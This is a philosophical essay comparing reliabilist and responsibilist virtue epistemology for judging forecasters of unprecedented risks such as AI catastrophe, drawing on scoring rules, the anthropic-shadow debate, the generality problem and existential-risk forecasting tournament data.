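# Reliabilist and responsibilist standards for judging people who reason about unprecedented risks

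## What are the reliabilist and responsibilist standards?

Virtue epistemologists judge a belief by the qualities of the person who holds it. A belief may be poor because the believer was hasty, for instance, or good because she has excellent eyesight. Ernest Sosa began the modern movement with his 1980 paper "The Raft and the Pyramid". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* sets out the usual division of his successors into two camps. Virtue reliabilists count any stable ability that leads a person to the truth as an intellectual virtue. Virtue responsibilists reserve the term for the character traits of a conscientious inquirer, such as open-mindedness, carefulness and intellectual courage.

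Reliabilists and responsibilists will often admire the same people when we can check those people's judgements against events. They are more likely to disagree about whom to admire when the judgements concern an unprecedented risk, meaning a possible harm with no past instance of its kind, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Nobody can estimate the frequency of such a harm from history.

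Ana and Ben are two invented analysts. Ana has spent years forecasting short-term questions, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and her scored record is excellent. After an hour's thought, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.4%, or one in 250. Ben has no scored record, but he has studied the question carefully for two years and puts the chance at 3%, or about one in 33. Both mean the same event by "catastrophe". Who is the better reasoner?

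### Goldman's condition on belief

A belief is justified when a person holds it properly, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of physicists in the late 1700s, who had good reason to accept Newton's mechanics even though Einstein later showed that Newton was wrong. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Feldman and Conee (1985) argue in *Evidentialism* that it is the quality of the believer's evidence. Virtue reliabilism descends from a different answer, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979.

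Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable belief-forming process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He began with ways of forming beliefs that nearly everyone distrusts, such as wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation, which all tend to produce error. Perception, memory and good reasoning, which we trust, mostly produce truths. The more reliable the process, the better justified the belief. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpsed it far off, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

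Goldman left two things vague on purpose, since he thought the everyday concept of justification was vague there too. He did not say how reliable a process must be, except that it need not be perfect. He also did not settle whether a process's "tendency" to produce true beliefs means the share of truths it actually yields in the long run or the share it would yield across both actual and merely possible cases. This ambiguity matters little for eyesight, because the two shares are presumably close. It matters more for ways of thinking about events that have never occurred, because there is no actual long run of cases to count.

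Goldman also had to amend the simple principle, because even flawless reasoning can lead to false conclusions when its premises are false. He therefore distinguished processes that take no beliefs as input, such as perception, from processes that do, such as inference. Processes of the first kind must be reliable outright. Processes of the second kind need only be conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of their conclusions are true when their premises are true, but the premises must also be justified, as must any beliefs they were inferred from. This requirement is demanding for Ben, because he has spent much of his two years on long chains of inference. Even if every step is sound, his 3% estimate could lack justification if an early assumption about how AI systems develop came from a hunch. Ana's chain of inference is shorter, but its starting premises must be justified too.

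On this account, the believer need not know that the process is reliable. Goldman gives the example of a person who once had compelling evidence for a belief, has forgotten that evidence, and still holds the belief through memory. The belief stays justified even though the person cannot defend it. Goldman is therefore an externalist, since he denies that justification depends only on what is available from the believer's own perspective, which internalists affirm. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, points out a consequence that many find disturbing. Vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, so two people could have exactly the same experiences and, partly by luck, only one of them would have justified beliefs.

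Internalists often expect justification to help a person choose which beliefs to keep and which to drop, and a fact the person has no access to is of little use for that. On the externalist view, Ben's 3% may be justified even though neither he nor anyone else can show that it is.

### How to score a probability

Goldman's test counts true and false beliefs, but Ana's estimate of 0.4% isn't simply true or false. If the catastrophe happened, she could reply that she had never called it impossible. We need different measures to judge the reliability of someone who gives probabilities, and forecasters commonly use two.

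A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events she gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged across questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

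Suppose Ana gives a 20% probability to each of five events and exactly one happens. Her calibration on this small set is perfect. Her squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for the event that happened and 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the other four. The total is 0.80, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.16. A colleague gives 60% to the event that happened and 10% to each of the others. His squared errors are 0.16 and four times 0.01, which total 0.20 and give a Brier score of 0.04. Lower scores are better, so he did much better than Ana despite her perfect calibration.

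Someone who knows only that about one in five such events happens can be well calibrated by answering 20% every time. The Brier score also rewards distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones. Five questions are far too few to show either skill, so a serious track record, meaning a person's past judgements on questions whose answers we now know, covers many more. Both measures require known outcomes. Ana has plenty for her short-term questions, but neither analyst has one for the catastrophe.

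### Virtue as an ability to reach the truth

Goldman's principle concerns a belief and the process behind it. Sosa and John Greco shifted the focus to the person. Sosa broadly defines an intellectual virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*). Under his more careful definition, a person has a virtue relative to an environment E if, because of her inner nature I, she would mostly attain the truth and avoid error in a field of propositions F when in conditions C.

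These qualifications matter a good deal for Ana. Her record is evidence of a virtue in one field, questions that resolve soon, in the kind of world where she earned it. Nobody can tell from the definition alone whether the field includes AI catastrophe. Someone may have superb eyesight by day and see almost nothing at dusk, and we would not call the daytime ability a sham on that account, only limited. (Sosa later put the idea in terms of competence, a disposition to succeed when one tries, under suitable conditions.)

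Greco defines intellectual virtues much as Sosa does, as innate faculties or acquired habits that enable a person to reach truth and avoid error in some relevant field. In *Virtues in Epistemology*, he contrasts this minimal notion with accounts that build a desire for truth into virtue itself. Motive still has a place in his theory of knowledge, which requires that a person hold a belief because of an intellectual virtue and that the belief come from dispositions she shows when she is trying to believe what is true. On this view, a lucky guess is not knowledge because the guesser's abilities do not explain why she got it right.

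### Virtue as conscientious character

Responsibilists start from the idea that inquiry is something people do. Lorraine Code, who published *Epistemic Responsibility* in 1987, welcomed Sosa's turn towards the person but thought he had not gone far enough. She argued that a passive recording device can be reliable, but only an active agent who makes choices can be responsible or irresponsible, or fail to meet obligations to fellow inquirers. Code made epistemic responsibility the chief intellectual virtue, from which others such as honesty and open-mindedness stem. It includes a kind of realism, in that the virtuous thinker tries to do justice to the world and values finding out how things really are.

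James Montmarquet's chief virtue, epistemic conscientiousness, is the desire to reach the truth and avoid error. Because a fanatic can also have this desire, Montmarquet added virtues to regulate it. A conscientious person is impartial, which involves being open to other people's ideas and keenly aware that she may be wrong. She is also sober, so she does not embrace exciting ideas beyond what her evidence supports, and she has the courage to examine alternatives to popular beliefs and to persevere against opposition. He held that whether these traits are virtues does not depend on how often they actually lead to truth.

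This list does not automatically favour Ben. Either a sober inquirer or an enthusiast might spend two years on one alarming subject, and we cannot tell which he is from the hours alone. Ana may have earned her record through the self-doubt that Montmarquet praises. A responsibilist would want to know whether Ben looked for the best case against his own view, and whether Ana stopped after an hour because she had reason to think that more study would change little or because she was bored.

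Linda Zagzebski is usually classed as a responsibilist, but her definition of virtue includes a reliability requirement. *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" with a motivation component and a success component. An open-minded person wants the truth, wants to weigh other people's views on their merits for that reason, and reliably does so. In *Responses* (2000), Zagzebski says that someone who means to be kind but is so inept that he constantly hurts people lacks the virtue of kindness, and she holds that we would not call open-mindedness or carefulness virtues unless we thought they led to truth. She also requires more than success, denying knowledge to a savant who produces right answers but can say nothing about how he reached them. Ben could fail the reliability requirement while doing everything a careful person does.

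Jason Baehr drops that requirement. Baehr (2023), like other responsibilists of this type, holds that a person's intellectual character depends on her orientation towards knowledge, truth and understanding. According to a review of *The Inquiring Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines a virtue more fully as a character trait that adds to a person's intellectual worth because it involves a positive orientation towards such goods. Whether the trait leads to truth is partly a matter of luck, and Baehr does not think personal worth should depend on luck. The virtuous person needs only a reasonable belief that her way of inquiring is reliable. If Ben reasonably believes this of his own way of inquiring, he can meet Baehr's standard without any scored forecasts.

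Responsibilists often lean towards internalism, and Axtell (1997), in *Recent Work on Virtue Epistemology*, saw a close connection between responsibilism and internalism. People can more easily tell by reflection that they have skipped the opposing arguments than how often they are wrong. However, while Code's account is internalist, Zagzebski is an externalist about knowledge because she does not require introspective access to the link between a belief and its ground.

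### What we judge, and why

"Who is the better reasoner?" combines several questions. One can judge a belief, such as Ana's 0.4%, or Ana herself. One can also judge a method, such as an hour's thought by a practised forecaster or two years of specialised study, or a group, such as a forecasting team or a research field. These judgments can differ, since a skilled forecaster can form a careless belief and a conscientious person can learn a bad method from a bad teacher. Jonathan Kvanvig, another early virtue epistemologist, wanted to know what makes physics better than astrology, which is a question about communities and the knowledge they build up, and hardly about the character of any one astrologer.

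The reason for judging matters just as much. A minister deciding whose number to use wants the adviser who is more likely to be right on this question, and she cares about the adviser's love of truth only as a clue to that. When we assign blame, we look at how the adviser reached her number. If officials had relied on Ana's 0.4%, taken no precautions, and disaster had followed, we would ask whether an hour was enough, given the stakes and what she could have found out. Montmarquet's theory grew out of cases like this, in which a person does something wrong that seems justified from her own point of view. He thought she escapes blame only if the beliefs behind the act came from an exercise of intellectual virtue. Someone who wants to improve inquiry needs to know which habits to teach. Scores help with this because a forecaster can quickly see from them where she goes wrong. In a field without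 scores, a teacher has little to work with except the habits themselves.

Reliabilist standards tend to matter more for deciding whom to trust, and responsibilist standards for deciding whom to blame. But the minister has no reliability figure for either adviser on the question she cares about, so she may have to decide whom to trust by how carefully each of them worked.

### Are the two kinds of virtue compatible?

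Several philosophers think that reliabilists and responsibilists describe different excellences and need not disagree, since good memory and open-mindedness both help to make an excellent thinker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article goes further and argues that a consistent reliabilist has to count character traits as virtues. Reliabilists care about whatever explains a person's success in reaching the truth. Working eyes explain a true belief about the colour of a wall, but a discovery in science or history is usually explained by persistence, thoroughness or ingenuity. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual virtue* (2018) describes reliabilists as already counting any stable, reliable disposition as a virtue, including open-mindedness.

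Simple perceptual knowledge is a problem for any responsibilist who makes traits like courage and fair-mindedness necessary for all knowledge. When the lights go out at night, a person at her desk knows at once that the room has gone dark, and she needs none of these traits to know it. Zagzebski answers that perception is seldom purely passive, and that such cases are at most low-grade knowledge. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, argues that Greco and Sosa have conceded so much to character and responsible agency that the two strands are no longer essentially different kinds of theory. In her view, the two sides now disagree mainly about how much weight responsibility should carry and whether the virtues must involve a motive.

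Her argument is persuasive for knowledge in general, where anyone can see a careful person's successes. It is less helpful for judging Ana and Ben. A reliabilist will count Ben's carefulness as a virtue only if it tends to produce accurate beliefs about questions like this one, while a responsibilist of Baehr's kind will count it as a virtue without first knowing whether it does.

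## Why can a forecast of catastrophe not earn a track record?

To learn whether Ben's carefulness produces accurate beliefs, a reliabilist would want to score many forecasts against their outcomes, as forecasters do with elections and parliamentary bills. But whether AI causes a catastrophe this century will give her at most one outcome, which is barely enough to tell whether 0.4% or 3% was the better forecast.

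### One outcome, and perhaps nobody to score it

If the century ends safely, Ana's squared error is 0.004², or 0.000016, and Ben's is 0.03², or 0.0009, so Ana scores better by less than a thousandth of a point. This result shouldn't embarrass Ben, because his own estimate implied a 97% chance that Ana would score better. A third analyst who said 0% without thinking would score better than both.

If the catastrophe happens, Ben's score of 0.941 is better than Ana's 0.992, because lower is better. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Any score that people see on an extinction question will therefore favour whoever gave the lowest probability.

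Survivors can learn something from having survived, but very little. A minister might be sure that one of the two analysts has the right probability and think each equally likely to be right. A safe century had a 99.6% chance on Ana's estimate and a 97% chance on Ben's, a ratio of 1.027, so after it the minister should be 50.7% confident in Ana, up from 50%. She would learn much more from a catastrophe that she survived, after which she should be 88% confident in Ben.

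### How many cases would settle it?

Suppose, unrealistically, that there were many independent questions of this kind. Ana gives each one the probability p = 0.004, Ben gives each one q = 0.03, and Ben's probability is correct. We can work out how many questions it would take for his better judgement to show in the Brier scores.

Let x be the outcome of a question, 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. Ana's squared error minus Ben's is (p − x)² − (q − x)², which simplifies to p² − q² + 2x(q − p). Since x averages q when Ben is right, the expected gap is

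(q − p)² = 0.026² = 0.000676.

Luck enters only through x, whose standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), or about 0.17. The standard deviation of the gap on one question is therefore

2(q − p)√(q(1 − q)) ≈ 0.0089,

which is thirteen times the gap itself. Averaging over n questions divides this spread by √n, and the result is the standard error. For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, we need

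n = 16q(1 − q)/(q − p)² ≈ 690.

The number also has a simpler explanation. Ben's average score beats Ana's whenever catastrophes happen in more than 1.7% of cases, the midpoint between their estimates, or at least 12 of 690. If Ben is right, the expected count is about 21 with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the break-even point is two standard deviations below it.

At one question per century, the contest would last 69,000 years and include about 21 catastrophes. The logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, would reduce the number of questions to about 400. Closer disagreements take much longer to settle, because the difference between the estimates is squared in the denominator. If Ana had said 2%, Ben would need about 4,700 questions.

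### What a quiet past can show

Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on how likely an event is when it has never happened. If the chance of the event is r in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Any r that makes this less than 5% is too high to be plausible. The cut-off is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

No nuclear war has broken out in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. By the rule of three, this record puts an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7%, on the annual risk. That limit offers little reassurance, since a risk of 3.7% a year would make a nuclear war within the next century about 98% likely. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero. Nor are the years comparable trials, because the risk when one country had a handful of bombs may differ greatly from the risk with thousands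 of missiles on alert.

A longer record gives a much tighter limit. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, without natural disasters wiping it out. The rule of three then puts the natural risk of extinction below 0.15% a century, which is even lower than Ana's figure for AI.

For a technology that nobody has built yet, n is 0. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so zero catastrophes in zero trials was certain whatever the risk, and the upper limit is 100%. People who fear a catastrophe from AI mostly expect it from systems more capable than those built so far. If only such systems count, there have been no trials yet, though an optimist might count each year or each new system in AI's decades of history as a trial that ended safely. It would take about 100 centuries of trials without a catastrophe for the rule to lower the limit to Ben's 3%, and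 750 to lower it to Ana's 0.4%.

A forecaster without a track record may still be reliable. Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, imagines a patient who gains a perfect ability to add through surgery but dies of complications before adding anything. She was reliable, because she would have got every sum right. Ben may be reliable in the same way, but we can't tell, just as we couldn't tell from the patient's record whether her operation had worked.

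### The anthropic shadow

Even a long record without a catastrophe may mislead, since people can only look back on histories they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes us systematically underestimate the risk of the most destructive events. Geologists could never find the crater of an asteroid 100 kilometres wide that struck within the last million years, however common such asteroids are, because nobody would be here to look. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of history that no observer could find in their own past.

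The simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues has a single possible supervolcanic eruption, with a probability P of happening in some past period and a probability Q that humanity survives it. Given that we exist, the probability that the eruption happened is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 1/11, or about 9%, while the true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, so they concluded that the historical record gives no trustworthy estimate of the risk from events that nobody could survive. They were mainly concerned with natural hazards whose frequency scientists infer from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars.

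Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a very long line of generations, each of which faced the same chance of an eruption. Jack counts the past eruptions, none of them fatal. Jill studies the same record from Mars, where there is no danger. Her existence never depended on Earth's luck, so she can take the observed frequency at face value. Jack and Jill can share all their evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That difference is not evidence about volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

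The factor of 5.5 is wrong because it ignores the evidence from a long line of survivors. Suppose Jack knows that no eruption has been fatal and then learns that eruptions came before one generation in eleven. Taken alone, the second fact suggests a true chance of about one in two, because lines of people who survive deadly eruptions tend to have had unusually few of them. But a long line of survivors was already strong evidence that eruptions are rare. If eruptions had come before every second generation and been fatal nine times in ten, the line would almost certainly have ended long ago. The two effects cancel, so Jack should estimate a chance close to one in eleven. Thomas thinks his opponents account for the first effect but forget the second, much as a doctor might trust a negative test while forgetting that nearly all her patients have the disease.

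Believers in the anthropic shadow often compare us to someone fishing with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches no small fish, but she can't infer from this how many there are. Thomas replies that this depends on how she got the net. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, the fact that anyone is alive to look at the record is evidence about the risk.

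Thomas's argument is persuasive for long records, but it depends on a contested assumption about when people should match their confidence to known chances. He thinks Jack and Jill should do so in their ordinary circumstances, and that it matters little what someone with no idea who or where she is should think. On his view, we can also take the 2,000 centuries of human survival at face value. The same goes for the decay of the cosmic vacuum, which would destroy everything in its path at the speed of light. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided appealing directly to our survival by arguing from how late the Earth formed, and estimated that the typical waiting time for such an event is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas instead counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which gives at least 4.5 billion years by the rule of three.

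The dispute over the anthropic shadow is about how to read a record of past dangers. Dangerous AI has no such record, so the dispute makes no difference in Ana and Ben's case.

### What kind of forecasting is it?

Ana may object that she has a record of hundreds of scored forecasts. Whether it counts depends on how we classify the reasoning that led her to 0.4%, and reliabilists have struggled with how to classify reasoning since Goldman first raised the problem.

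A belief comes from a particular series of events in someone's head, which happens once. Only a repeatable type of process can have a rate of success, and every particular process belongs to countless types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) introduced the standard example, in which Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near the house. The process could be classed as perception, as vision, or as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. These types have different reliabilities, and the generality problem is that a reliabilist has to say which one settles whether Smith's belief is justified. Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the type, since anyone who chooses case by case can reach the verdict they want. The rule must also give sensible verdicts and must not bring in some other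 standard of good belief.

Statisticians have a similar difficulty, because the frequency of an event depends on the reference class, the group of cases they choose to count. Ana's 0.4% could be grouped with forecasts in general, where her record is excellent, with forecasts about technology, where it is presumably shorter, or with forecasts of extinction, where she has none. Forecasting tournaments may show how far skill carries over between types, but none has yet scored a century-long forecast.

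Describing the process in full detail does not avoid the choice, as Conee and Feldman show with the case of Jones, who identifies trees by numerology. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with exactly that look, then the process of moving from that look to that belief never produces a false belief, so his belief counts as the product of a perfectly reliable process. With a type that narrow, the same would be true of someone who predicted an AI catastrophe from the date of a comet and happened to be right.

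Virtue reliabilists still face the generality problem when they judge people instead of beliefs. Madison points out in *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?* that we can describe a person's abilities as broadly or narrowly as we describe processes. Someone reading the time from a watch could be said to use perception, eyesight, or eyesight in good light while sober. Sosa's definition of intellectual virtue raises the same problem, because we have to choose a field of propositions and suitable conditions.

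### Replies to the generality problem

Some reliabilists let ordinary speakers decide which type of process produced a belief. People tend to describe things at the same middle level, saying "dog" where they could have said "animal" or "labrador". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* reports Erik Olsson's suggestion that they would describe ways of forming beliefs just as uniformly. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and they largely agreed on the verb for how each character had done so. People would probably say that Ana made a forecast, and her whole record would then count in her favour. But a habit of speech gives us no reason to expect the record to carry over. Conee and Feldman had already noted that everyday types cover both good and bad beliefs. For example, a hasty glance is enough to know that there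 is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has.

Other reliabilists look to psychology. James Beebe takes the relevant type to be an information-processing procedure, which he narrows by dividing its uses into classes. The right class is the broadest one that contains the belief and that we cannot split further in a way that changes the success rate. This test is sensible, but to apply it to Ana we would have to check whether her method does worse on questions about extinction than on questions about bills, and nobody has any results for extinction. Jack Lyons also includes in the type the conditions that affect how well a procedure works, such as lighting for vision. That makes the types narrower, and a narrower type will usually have fewer past cases to count.

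A third suggestion is that context determines the type. Mark Heller observed that people use the word "reliable" every day without confusion. Conee and Feldman reply that most conversations don't determine a particular type, although some do. The minister's may, because she wants to know whether to trust Ana about an unprecedented technology over a century. If so, the relevant type is one for which Ana has no record. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* proposes instead that the type depends on how a person arrived at her degree of confidence. If Ana settled on 0.4% because her forecasts usually turn out well, her method is to extend a short-term record to a long-term question, and the reliability of that method is in doubt.

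Goldman came to think that we can judge a process reliable without describing it exactly. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and concludes that her technique is reliable, even though he could not describe it in detail. That seems right, but Henry has seen the results of her shots. The argument supports Ana on short-term questions, but it supports neither analyst on the catastrophe, since nobody has seen how their forecasts of such an event turn out. Ben cannot solve this problem by breaking the question into parts. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive AI and uses them to estimate the probability that it will not. Some steps in such an estimate may have reference classes of their own, such as how often governments have managed to halt a technology, but nobody has ever checked the final answers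 that the method of combining them gives.

Juan Comesaña combines reliabilism with evidentialism by tying the type of belief-forming process to the evidence on which a person bases her belief. His *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* extends the approach to degrees of confidence and argues that the probability involved can only be evidential, meaning roughly how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Ben's 3% is then a good estimate if his evidence supports about that much confidence, which we can discuss before anything happens. Beddor also finds combining reliabilism and evidentialism promising. But a reliabilist who takes this route no longer asks how often Ben's way of thinking succeeds. Conee and Feldman warned that a theory whose only types were belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence would be reliabilist in name only.

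## Does accuracy on short-term questions show who is right about long-term catastrophe?

Ana might still defend her 0.4% with evidence about other forecasters. Nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but we can check whether people who do well on short-term questions tend to think catastrophe unlikely. If they do, and people with poor records tend to think it likely, a reliabilist has some reason to side with Ana. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, began gathering data for this comparison in 2022.

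### The tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had shown exceptional accuracy in earlier tournaments on short-term questions. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions ranged from how well AI systems would do on particular tests within two years to whether humanity would be extinct by 2100.

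Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. They then moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before revising their forecasts for the last time. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions due after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

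The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

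The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and those for AI come from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Ben's 3% and Ana's 0.4% almost exactly match the last row. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

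Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of argument, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later gave mundane explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

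The experts' medians should be read with some caution. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI, compared with 88 superforecasters. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who found the subject far-fetched may have stayed away.

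Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the gap between 0.38% and 3% would remain if the questions were worded differently.

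The gap might matter less to a minister deciding where to spend money than to a philosopher. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks.

### The first 38 answers

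By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The difference between the best and worst groups in the tournament, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst only about 55% of the time. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

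Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of participants' answers improved it by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. A minister who has only Ana and Ben to consult would presumably get a more accurate forecast by asking thirty more people and taking the median.

The institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The combined forecast did not beat the trend rule either. It may have beaten the "no change" rule, but the evidence is weak.

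This result makes it hard to infer long-term reliability from a short-term record. On these 38 questions, predicting "no change" did at least as well as a typical superforecaster, so a reliabilist who considered only this record would have to trust that rule at least as much. Applied to human extinction, the rule gives a probability of zero for every year from now on, which nobody would accept as an estimate of the risk. Ana does more than apply a rule, but she needs some reason other than her score to think that her method is better suited to the question.

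### A correlation near zero

The institute tested whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their views about catastrophe. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlation between accuracy and each long-term risk estimate was close to zero, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

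If all 169 participants entered the calculation, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction. The data therefore rule out a strong link between participants' scores and their beliefs about extinction. They do not rule out a moderate link between those beliefs and participants' underlying skill, because 38 questions measure skill badly. Random error in the scores shrinks the correlation, multiplying it by the square root of the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences in skill. If that share were only a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which a group of this size could easily miss.

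Ana and Ben disagree about small probabilities. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and those results barely help distinguish a good judge of small probabilities from a poor one.

Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero could mean either that short-term skill doesn't help people predict catastrophe, or that it does help but skilled forecasters still disagree because the evidence is thin. A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret, because accurate forecasters might share a habit, such as expecting little to change, that works well over two years but fails badly when something unprecedented happens. The institute concluded only that short-term accuracy gives limited evidence so far about whose long-term estimates are most credible. So neither Ana nor Ben can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

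### From months to decades

There is little evidence on whether people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that most past long-range forecasts cannot be scored properly. Some were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters seldom attached probabilities, and there was often no simple rule to compare their forecasts with.

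Philip Tetlock's research is the best exception, but the forecasts it tested don't reach far enough ahead. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months away. His earlier study of political experts included questions up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. People often cite this study as showing that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years. Open Philanthropy found that accuracy had declined towards chance, but by less than its researcher had assumed on first hearing the claim.

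According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, a 2026 study examined a much larger set of forecasts, about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Forecasts can be well calibrated across a million questions and still be badly calibrated on the few that matter most, so this result gives Ana less support than the study's size suggests.

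Forecasting skill can fail to carry over from one kind of question to another, even when the time horizon is the same. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Any serious estimate of AI risk depends on the answers to a series of conditional questions.

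Almost no forecasts about the arrival of human-level AI can be checked yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, about eight years after participants answered them. The results will show whether the people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

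### AI moved faster than most forecasters expected

The tournament's two groups scored about equally overall, but not on AI. The institute compared the probabilities the groups had given with the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
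| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' median forecast for the gold medal was 2035, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the four outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts.

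A minister who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now trust the experts more, because they gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, and she should be more than 98% confident in the experts. But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. If she treats them as a single surprise with a typical ratio of 2.8, her confidence should be about 74%. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between.

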